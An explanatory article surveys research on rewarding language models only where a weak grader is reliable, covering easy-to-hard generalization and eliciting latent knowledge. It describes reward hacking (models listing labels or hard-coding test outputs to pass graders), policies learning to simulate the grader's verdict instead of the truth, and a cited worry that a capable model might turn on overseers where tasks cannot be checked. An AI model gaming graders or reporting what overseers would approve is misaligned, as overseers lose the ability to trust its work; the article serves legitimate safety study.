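# Training reward only where a weak grader is known to be reliable

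## What does it mean to reward a model only where its grader is reliable?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. The grader may be a person comparing two answers, a second language model working from a marking scheme, or a program that runs submitted code against tests. The model in training is called the policy, a technical term for a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. Because graders make mistakes, researchers have proposed giving reward only inside the grader's reliable region, the set of problems or responses on which its verdicts are almost always right.

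*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a simple way to track those mistakes. The grader returns 1 if it accepts a response and 0 if it rejects it. An accepted error is a response that fails the intended task but still gets a 1. If the policy gives a correct response with probability G and an accepted error with probability H, its average reward is G + H, assuming, as the paper does, that the grader never rejects correct work. Training increases this sum regardless of how it is split between G and H. Suppose a policy starts with G = 0.50 and H = 0.05. Its average reward is 0.55, and about 9% of the responses the grader accepts are wrong. If G then falls to 0.45 and H rises to 0.30 during training, the average reward increases to 0.75, but 40% of the accepted responses are wrong.

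Exploitation, also called reward hacking, is training that raises the reward by producing more errors that the grader accepts. Moya and colleagues describe a case from inductive reasoning, where a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label instead. The grader accepted these lists because it checked only whether the given examples came out right. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since the lists earned a reward of 1 and the algorithm therefore made them more likely.

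Developers use graders weaker than the policy mostly because nothing better exists. A test suite covers a finite number of inputs, so code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Human experts can't reliably grade everything either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal et al., 2024) cites a finding that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the hypothetical case of a reviewer facing a million lines of complicated code from a model more capable than any human. Cost is another reason. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared models that mark responses against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on about 83% of medical criteria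 and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, but GPT-OSS-120B cost substantially more to run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argues that a weak grader may still be enough, because a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant ability and the grader only needs to draw it out.

### Three ways to withhold reward

The simplest restriction is to choose, before training, only problems whose answers developers can check. Hase and colleagues, for instance, trained models on high-school science questions and tested them on college-level ones, partly because labels for hard problems cost more and contain more errors. "Easy" here has to mean easy to grade, and a problem that is easy to grade may still be hard to solve. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as difficult as research on AI safety, and that people can judge the cryptography better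 only because far more labour has gone into it. If so, developers could train models on difficult work that they can still grade.

Filtering by confidence instead starts from all the problems and discards labels. A weak model labels the whole pool, each label gets a score for how likely it is to be correct, and only high-scoring labels are used for training. Coverage is the share of examples that keep their label, and purity is the share of kept labels that are correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) computes the score from the weak model's internal activations. The labels it kept had a purity of 98% on general-knowledge questions but 69% on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The paper also warns that more common signals, such as the weak model's own rating of its answer, often give high scores to wrong labels. A high-scoring label that marks a bad response as good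 is a confident error, which no confidence threshold removes. Ansh describes a version in which a human rater records how sure they are of each comparison between two responses, and only the sure comparisons are used to train a reward model, which predicts the rater's preferences.

With grader abstention, the grader declines to score some responses as they arrive during reinforcement learning. The training algorithm still needs a reward for those responses, and papers differ on what to supply. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a formal proof check tests the answer that the policy gives most often. For cases where the check is inconclusive, the paper's analysis compares rewarding the majority answer anyway, giving every response zero, and using a purpose-built fallback reward. *VICT* (2026) describes a correction to an existing training signal. Where the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the correction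 drops to zero, which leaves the existing signal and any faults in it unchanged.

Abstaining also differs from giving a zero reward. Under GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response against the average of several responses to the same prompt, a response that gets a zero when the others get ones becomes less likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind in training on software tasks. After a submission passes the tests, a second model checks the code for reward hacking. Submissions that it classifies as successful hacks receive zero reward, but any hack it misses keeps its full reward.

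### Fixed labels and live grading

How much protection these restrictions give depends on whether the policy can affect the verdicts. The policy cannot change the list of prompts or any labels written before training. If some of those labels are wrong, the policy may learn the errors, but it cannot add new ones to the set.

Live grading has no such limit, because the policy writes the responses that the grader scores. As training changes the policy, its responses come to differ from the sample used to measure the grader's accuracy. Moya and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted responses, so a larger share strengthens the push toward more such errors. Other effects of the same update can cancel that push, so the share is not guaranteed to grow.

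Mahmoud and colleagues measured such growth. On the untrained model's responses to medical questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria, as judged by a majority of the stronger panel. They then trained the model against GPT-4o-mini and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria the grader had newly credited. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start and 65% late in training. These figures are not comparable with the 10%, which is a share of all criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rejected share of new credits stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, so the stronger grader stopped the growth but still made errors.

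Easy prompts count as fixed data only if the model learns by imitating stored answers. If the policy writes its own solutions and a test suite scores them, the problems are fixed but the responses are generated during training, and a bad solution that passes the tests on an easy problem earns as much reward as a good one. Developers can also use stored labels to train a reward model, which then scores new responses. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a grader on mathematics problems from the lowest three of five difficulty levels, where human supervision is good. They then used it to score solutions to problems from the top two levels, well outside the reliable region that the human labels came from.

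### A thousand problems

Suppose a grader is 98% accurate on 700 easy problems and 70% accurate on 300 hard ones. It gets 14 verdicts wrong on the easy problems and 90 on the hard ones. If the developer rewards the model only on the easy problems, coverage (the share of problems used) falls from 100% to 70%, and purity (the share of verdicts used that are correct) rises from 89.6% to 98%. But the developer also loses 210 correct verdicts on the hard problems, where the model probably had most to learn.

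People will still ask the finished model questions like the 300 dropped from training, and training on the other 700 will shape its answers. Because the 300 earn no reward, the quality of those answers depends entirely on how well training on easy problems carries over to hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

The 14 errors are easier to overlook. If they are fixed labels, their effect depends heavily on what kind of errors they are. Burns and colleagues built sets of artificial labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, a model trained on them became substantially more accurate than the labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the errors were easy for the model to reproduce, it mostly reproduced them and ended up little more accurate than the labels.

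If the grader scores new responses during training, the number of errors can grow beyond the initial 14. Suppose the responses are programs, and on 14 of the 700 easy problems the policy hard-coded the outputs that the tests check for. Suppose also that the same trick would pass the tests on 200 of the 700. The grader is 98% accurate on the easy-problem responses collected so far, but if training spreads the trick to all 200, its accuracy on those problems falls to about 71%, even though the tests haven't changed. Leaving out the 300 hard problems doesn't prevent this.

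In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen to follow no pattern. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions. The grader's rule was fixed, so the increase came from the models shifting toward wrong answers it accepted. On new questions, it accepted 35–36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance, so the heavy exploitation did not spread beyond the training questions.

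Errors that follow a pattern spread further. Another grader in the same study, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that one model gave in training about the capitals of former states. After training, the model refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, all of which it had known before. Because the grader's errors were rejections of correct answers, the result does not show that accepted errors spread in the same way. It does show that a dozen verdicts out of 750 can decide how a model treats a whole category, which is a reason not to dismiss 14 out of 700.

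### Skill and aim

A model trained on the 700 graded problems may or may not have the skill to solve the 300 ungraded ones, which are harder. It also may or may not keep the intended aim on those problems, which is to do the task the developers meant rather than to produce what the grader would accept.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate a model's skill from its aim using the example of a model that learns to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and every label is right. Two policies fit this training perfectly. One predicts whether the code works, and the other predicts what the engineer would say about it. They differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. The second policy is called an evaluation simulator, and it may be highly skilled. Failure on the 300 hard problems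 might reveal a lack of skill, but high marks from the same engineer would not show which aim the model had learned, because both policies would get them. To tell the policies apart, developers need problems on which the engineer is wrong and someone else has the right answer, and they have no such problems for tasks that no person can check.

Some plans for supervising very capable systems nonetheless depend on this step. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that people, with help from AI tools, should supervise a model directly wherever they can judge its behaviour and rely on generalization where they cannot. He called this reliance a "leap of faith on generalization" and worried that a superhuman model would probably recognise the tasks nobody can check, and that these are a natural place for it to turn against its overseers.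 He thought generalization might work better as a way to validate a model trained by other means.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for developers who want AI systems to do safety research. They can train on tasks that are easier to supervise and trust the transfer to hard tasks, or they can improve oversight of the hard tasks themselves. The paper points out that trusting the transfer means predicting it, since nobody can measure generalization to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. Either a theory of generalization good enough to make such predictions or better oversight of the hard tasks would solve this, but the lack of such oversight was the reason for restricting training in the first place. Leike's later post, *Alignment is not solved*, reports little progress in overseeing hard tasks without clear criteria,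 although his team's oversight research had concentrated on them for a good part of 2025. He could not say why, but the team's best guess was that the tasks of this kind for which they had labels don't benefit from extra reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve.

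## How well do models and graders trained on easy problems handle hard ones?

A developer who gives no reward on hard problems is relying on easy-to-hard generalization. Published measurements of it range from almost complete transfer to none. The studies' headline numbers are hard to compare because they differ in what they count as easy, how far the hard problems are from the training problems, and which baselines they use.

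### The supervision gap

Hase and colleagues compare three accuracies, all measured on the same hard test questions. *Unsupervised* is the accuracy of a model that has had no examples of the task. *Easy* is its accuracy after training on easy examples, and *Hard* is its accuracy after training on hard examples with correct labels. The supervision gap recovered, or SGR, is

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

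Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 57% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. Easy training gained 7 points and hard training gained 10, so the SGR is 70%. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples were as useful as hard ones, 0% means that they were useless, and a negative value means that they made the model worse.

The SGR is a ratio, so it can be high even when the gains are tiny, and in these experiments the gains were often modest. Llama-2-70b, the main model in the study, correctly answered 48.3% of a set of high-school and college science questions with no examples and 56.8% with ten examples drawn from both levels. With a gap of 8.5 points, an error of two points in the *Easy* score moves the SGR by more than 20 percentage points.

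The team used four sets of questions. ARC contains science questions for grades 3 to 8, and the science part of MMLU contains high-school and college questions. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. Six measures of hardness reflect human judgement or the form of the question: grade level, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh uses the errors of smaller language models to imitate a grader weaker than the policy. These measures agreed poorly with one another, but accuracy was lower on harder questions by nearly every measure.

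There were also three ways of training. The simplest puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. The others use 160 examples, either to train a small classifier on the model's internal activations or to fine-tune a limited set of added weights. With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
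|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU science | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

The evidence is much firmer for school science than for the rest. Hase and colleagues report a p-value of 0.079 for both MMLU and StrategyQA, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although they call the results statistically significant. When the test includes questions of every level, the intervals are considerably narrower and the estimates lie between 87% and 100%. Fine-tuning gave similar recovery on every set except GSM8K, where recovery was lower.

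Ten examples are too few to teach a model college chemistry, so the authors, like Burns and colleagues, think the examples draw out what the model already learned in pretraining. To check whether the examples only demonstrate the answer format, they substituted trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so format cannot be the whole explanation. They could not rule out that some test questions were in the pretraining data.

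A developer deciding whether to reward hard problems has to compare clean easy labels with noisy hard ones. Hase and colleagues simulated this on MMLU, giving the hard labels twice the error rate of the easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy set gave better accuracy on hard questions. The grader in the earlier thousand-problem example erred on 2% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, which favours the easy set even more. However, the simulation varied only the number of errors, and a real grader's errors usually follow a pattern. Hase and colleagues also assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

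### Wider gaps

Models recover less of the gap as the training problems get easier. On college science questions, Llama-2-70b recovered 97% of the gap with high-school examples, 74% with 8th-grade examples and still 57% with 3rd-grade examples. Part of the decline may come from different material, since the 3rd- and 8th-grade questions are from ARC and the others are from MMLU.

The results for chess puzzles are much less encouraging. The website Lichess gives each puzzle an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, based on how often people of known strength solve it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to give the best first move, using as many as 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff that they varied between 800 and 1300. After training, the models did better on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated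 2000 and above, they did about as well as a model with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

The SGR there would be about zero or slightly negative, if training on hard puzzles helps at all. These models had already seen many games by strong players in pretraining, so training on easy puzzles may have added little to their performance on the hardest ones. The rating is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it covers the whole sequence of moves and the models had to find only the first. But the labels were correct throughout, so poor grading cannot explain the result. A developer can train only on problems where the grader is perfectly reliable and still get no improvement on the hardest problems.

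### Sorting questions by what models find hard

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic results more broadly. They measured difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

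P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 88% for a test-taker two units above the question and 12% for one two units below. A fitting procedure starts from a grid of right and wrong answers and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain it.

The team ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using published results from 4,354 to 5,870 language models per benchmark and no human judgments of difficulty. The ranking barely changed when they refitted it with a random quarter of the models. They then sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

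Training mostly transferred only to questions of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. When the training and test bins were far apart, accuracy on several benchmarks fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Training on any bin produced almost no gain on ARC. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer, while Llama models mostly showed none. Training on hard questions did not solve the problem either. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions.

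### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues mainly blame the human measures of difficulty. In their data, questions of a given human difficulty are spread almost evenly over the ten bins. A 3rd-grade question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest bin, and two models with over 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An 8th-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest. If human labels match difficulty for models this loosely, a set of "easy" training examples will include many that are hard for models, and transfer will look better than it is.

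This explanation is only partial, because Hase and colleagues also used a hardness measure based on smaller models, and recovery stayed high. When people do the grading, the right measure is whether they can judge the answers, rather than how hard the questions are for models. The ten-bin results are more relevant when the grader is a weaker language model, which will tend to be reliable on questions that are easy for models.

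The starting models also differed. Llama-2-70b had no instruction training, and its GSM8K score rose from 4.8% to 56.2% when the prompt contained eight worked examples. Eight examples do not teach arithmetic, so most of that gain must come from the model learning how to respond. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so examples of any difficulty could help them less and harm them more.

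Fine-tuning itself can also lower accuracy. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with the MATH benchmark, every model got significantly worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by the models. Some of the losses on other benchmarks might have a similar cause, unrelated to difficulty. Training and testing a model on different questions from the same bin would help separate the two effects. The study uses each whole bin for both training and testing, so it lacks this comparison. Nobody can calculate an SGR from its results, because the calculation requires that model's accuracy as a ceiling.

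The size of the difficulty gap probably explains most of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues usually compared two or three broad levels, and their results got worse when they used 3rd-grade questions to prepare a model for college ones. The chess models improved well beyond their training range but not at the top of the difficulty scale. Kordi and colleagues accept that their findings fit the decline Hase and colleagues reported. All three sets of experiments are consistent with transfer that works across moderate difficulty gaps and weakens across large ones. None of them changes the difficulty measure while holding the model and training method fixed, so how much each factor contributes remains a guess.

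Another reason to discount the best figures comes from *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which argues that standard test sets make these methods look better than they are. The easy-trained probes examined in the paper became unreliable on less convenient data.

### What changes with reinforcement learning

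All of these experiments give the model answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce a good answer itself before it can be rewarded for one, so difficulty also affects whether it can learn from a problem at all. In the simplest form of GRPO, if two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

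*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) concludes that a problem's usefulness depends on how often the current policy can solve it. With eight attempts per problem, a policy that succeeds half the time will almost always produce a mixture of successes and failures. At a success rate of 95%, about a third of the groups of eight are mixed, and at 1% only about 8% are. As the policy masters an easy training set, fewer of the problems produce any update, so the developer has to add harder ones to keep the policy improving. Those harder problems may fall outside the range where the grader is reliable.

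Reinforcement learning on easy problems can still improve performance on harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on tasks of controlled complexity. Training on easy instances improved accuracy on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO did best, though accuracy declined as the instances became more complex. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised fine-tuning, which may be another reason they found weak transfer.

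The results are much worse when "hard" means that the policy almost never succeeds. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 mathematics problems that it almost never solved, even in many attempts, mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. They hoped that skills from the easier problems would help the model make a start on the hard ones. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then stalled and ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. The results were worse still when they mixed in problems that it solved about 60% of the time.

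The paper attributes this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward instead of finding reward elsewhere. The effect also appeared in training on just two problems, one easy and one hard. An unrelated easy problem held back progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem held it back less, but the model still needed many more steps than it did with the hard problem alone. All of these runs included hard problems and used a correct grader, so they do not show what training on easy problems alone would do. But they are evidence against the idea that practice on easy problems will automatically lead a policy to its first success on very hard ones.

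In a synthetic task from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), each problem requires a short series of decisions. Easy problems contain only easy decisions, while hard problems contain four difficult ones. After three passes through the training data, GRPO reached 99.1% on easy test problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A second method, which occasionally showed the policy a written rationale as a hint, reached 99.5% on the hard problems when tested without hints. Each run needed an average of only 7.4 accepted responses written with a hint. A few successes were enough to get learning started because the same difficult decisions recur across hard problems. More practice on easy problems would not have helped, because they contain none of those decisions.

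Simplifying hard problems is more promising than adding unrelated easy ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes training a model on reformulated, simpler versions of problems it could not solve. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% in earlier work. This helps a developer with a weak grader only if the grader can judge the simpler versions.

Reliable answers to hard problems seem to be worth paying for when they are available. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Pikus and colleagues that, for a fixed labelling budget, GRPO gains most from problems that are hard for the starting model. That conflicts with the advice to buy easy labels only if the hard labels are noisy, the situation Hase and colleagues simulated.

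Difficulty may also affect what kind of reasoning a model learns. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined a model's internal features after reinforcement learning on a single problem. Training on a problem the model always solved strengthened features for quick arithmetic and short answers. Training on a problem of medium difficulty strengthened features for working through a solution, such as substituting and simplifying. Training on a hard problem produced longer responses, but strengthened features related more to filler and connecting phrases than to calculation. Results from single problems may not carry over to ordinary training sets, but they suggest that a policy trained only on problems it already solves will mostly practice giving short answers.

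### When difficulty hardly matters

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, report a setting in which training difficulty made almost no difference. They studied on-policy distillation, where a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The score is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

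If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are reversed, the score is about −0.69 and the token becomes less likely.

The team built three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: one that the teacher had solved on all four attempts, one that it had failed on all four, and a random sample. For every pair of teacher and student, training on any of the three sets gave the student nearly the same average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In a separate comparison, the team trained students on either grade-school problems from GSM8K or the hardest problems from the DeepMath collection. Both groups kept more than 80% of the gain from training on a varied set, and their results differed by less than two points.

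Selecting problems by the student's success rate had little effect either. In one pair, the student averaged 41.4% with no selection, with only problems it always failed, and with only problems it always solved. Dropping only the problems it already solved raised the average to 42.0%.

This does not show that easy problems are always sufficient. The teacher gives the student information about which next step a better reasoner would take, and it can do so without judging whether the answer is right, even on a problem it fails to finish. A grader that returns only right or wrong supplies far less information, and when the policy is stronger than its grader, there may be no better model to act as teacher.

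In the same study, restricting the training prompts did not limit which of the teacher's behaviours the student learned. JustRL, a teacher specialised in mathematics, was worse at science than one of its students. Training that student on JustRL's scores lowered its science accuracy, even when every training prompt was a mathematics problem.

### Graders trained on easy problems

A developer can also ask a grader, instead of the policy, to make the jump from easy to hard. Sun and colleagues start from the idea that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a grader trained on easy problems may remain useful where a policy trained on them struggles. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels, and kept the solutions and answers only for levels 1 to 3. Their procedure had four steps:

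1. Fine-tune a language model on worked solutions to the easy problems. This is the policy. Stronger language models had written the solutions, which stood in for human demonstrations.
2. Train a reward model on the same easy problems. The version they relied on most scores each line of a solution, using either human labels or labels that a program estimated.
3. Have the policy attempt problems from all five levels, and have the reward model score the attempts.
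4. Use the scores either to choose among finished solutions, which is called reranking, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Their preferred form of reranking is weighted voting. Suppose three solutions to a problem give the answer 12 and the reward model scores each of them 0.2, while two others give 15 and score 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote would choose 12. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer, which gives 0.6 for 12 and 1.7 for 15, so it chooses 15.

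With 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test set that covers all five levels. Majority voting over 256 samples gave 46.0%. Weighted voting also had a larger advantage over majority voting on the harder problems, which is the paper's main evidence that graders generalize from easy to hard better than policies do. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% after fine-tuning to 34.0%. The best earlier result for a comparable model trained on all levels was 33.0%.

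These scores belong to 2024. In the 2026 distillation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student scored about 95% on MATH-500. What remains relevant is the comparison between training methods, shown here for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Reinforcement learning | Training problems | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
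| Iterative DPO | levels 1–5 | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| PPO, answer check only | levels 1–3 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO with reward model | levels 1–5 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

DPO trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses, and PPO is a reinforcement learning method that updates the policy using rewards for new responses. Almost all of the improvement from 28.8% to 34.0% came from the easy problems. The published percentages imply that the test contains 262 hard problems (levels 4 and 5), so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more correct answers. In a second series of runs with different training data, PPO with the reward model raised accuracy on the hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%, or seven more correct answers.

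The method rewards answers to hard problems (levels 4 and 5) using the reward model's unchecked grades, instead of withholding reward on them. The two DPO results are close to a direct comparison of these policies. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of the 262 hard test problems. It solved 42 after DPO training on easy problems only, but 28 when training also included hard problems graded by the reward model. PPO showed no such harm. With PPO, adding both the hard problems and the reward model raised the number solved from 40 to 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

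Reranking gave clearer benefits, including in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a grader on introductory coding problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. The chosen programs fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the model's single most likely program. On 100 competition problems, they solved three instead of one. Reranking doesn't change the policy's weights, so a mistake by the grader can spoil an answer without teaching the policy to repeat it.

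Sun and colleagues did not measure exploitation. They mention over-optimization, where selecting hard for a high score starts to favour the grader's mistakes, as a possible reason why weighted voting did better than taking the highest-scoring solution. This is plausible, because one wrong solution with a very high score is enough to produce a wrong answer when only the highest score counts, whereas several wrong solutions would usually have to agree on the same answer to win a vote. Over-optimization might also explain the drop from 42 to 28, but so might an unsuitable training setting or ordinary instability. To find out, they would have had to track the reward model's scores and the true accuracy on hard problems throughout training, and check whether the scores rose while accuracy did not. They judged the reward model mainly by how much it improved the final answers, so they do not report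 how often it accepted wrong solutions at levels 4 and 5.

The way they chose which model to keep could also have hidden some exploitation. For every reinforcement learning method, they picked the version with the highest accuracy on 500 validation problems with known answers, drawn from all five levels. If a policy had begun to exploit the reward model late in training, they would have picked an earlier version. A developer whose hard problems have no known answers could not run that check.

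## If every training reward is correct, can a model still learn to please the grader?

A policy can carry its skill over to hard problems but use it to predict the grader's opinion instead of the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this worry with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

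"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a reporter that answers whether a diamond is still in its vault. The reporter is trained only on scenarios that people fully understand, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two kinds of reporter fit the training labels perfectly, so the labels cannot favour either. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage. If a theft leaves no sign that a person could notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

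Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while the direct translator would lose reward for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and ask whether correct labels are enough.

They also consider getting better labels by having a person plan the tampering and then label the footage. That person would know what happened even when another viewer would be fooled. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person might think of. The reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more of the physics, but the same problem would remain for whatever people still did not know.

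### The code example in numbers

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems. To put numbers on their example of the engineer who labels code, suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs for training, all correctly. The model, which can find subtle flaws, is then given 100 programs whose flaws the engineer would miss.

| | 1,000 training programs | 100 subtly flawed programs |
|---|---|---|
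| Honest policy: true answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Honest policy: answers the engineer marks right | 1,000 | 0 |
| Evaluation simulator: true answers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Evaluation simulator: answers the engineer marks right | 1,000 | 100 |

On the flawed programs, the engineer's marks put the wrong policy first.

To state the theorems, let x stand for everything the policy sees, Y for the true answer, E for the grader's verdict and D for the policy's answer. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The two policies are

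honest policy: D = the value y with the highest P(Y = y | x)

evaluation simulator: D = the value y with the highest P(E = y | x)

Strictly, an honest answer is the one the policy itself assigns the highest probability to. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is honest, but wrong, when he repeats one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that the honest answer and the true answer are the same once a policy is capable enough and has enough information, so for such a policy we can use the true probabilities in place of its own.

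### When the grader makes learnable mistakes

A grader makes a learnable mistake if the two formulas give different answers for some x in training. A policy is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the grader makes a learnable mistake, every robustly capable policy is an evaluation simulator. The core of the proof is that an answer y earns reward with probability P(E = y | x), so the answer with the highest expected reward is, by definition, the simulator's.

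Suppose the engineer approves 95% of programs with a certain timing bug, though all of them are faulty. A model that recognises the bug earns reward 95% of the time by answering "correct" and 5% of the time by answering "faulty". Random errors don't have this effect, because if the engineer gets a random 10% of all verdicts wrong, the true answer still earns reward 90% of the time.

When there are only two possible answers, a policy that knows the truth can therefore gain from a mistake only if it can recognise a group of cases in which the grader is wrong more than half the time. We can't tell from the grader's overall accuracy whether such a group exists. In the earlier thousand-problem example, the grader was 98% accurate on 700 easy problems, so it made 14 errors. If all 14 fall on one recognisable kind of problem, the theorem applies. It would not apply to a grader that is only 70% accurate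 but errs at random.

The result has two limits. A policy that answers truthfully on those 14 problems loses only 2% of the reward, and real training often stops short of the maximum, so it may not teach the policy to repeat the errors. The proof also determines the policy's answers only where the mistakes occur in training, so it does not show that a policy that has learned to repeat 14 errors would simulate the grader on everything else.

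### When the grader makes no mistakes in training

The second theorem is the one that bears on training only inside the reliable region. Write S for the set of situations in training. Suppose that

for every situation in S, the most probable E equals the most probable Y;

for at least one situation outside S, they differ.

The honest policy and the evaluation simulator then both earn the maximum reward on S. If the training strategy is indifferent between policies that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the simulator.

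This rests on several assumptions. The reward depends only on what the policy answers and what the grader observes, because developers cannot read the policy's beliefs and reward them directly. The grader always gives its best guess, based on a correct model of the world, which the paper describes as too optimistic. People and the policy divide the world into the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one variable. That excludes cases where a model's concepts have no human equivalent, which Christiano and colleagues consider a central difficulty. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the policy's answer affect nothing except its reward, and that the best policy depend on the circumstances. These two conditions make it possible to infer what a capable policy believes, and so to call its answers dishonest.

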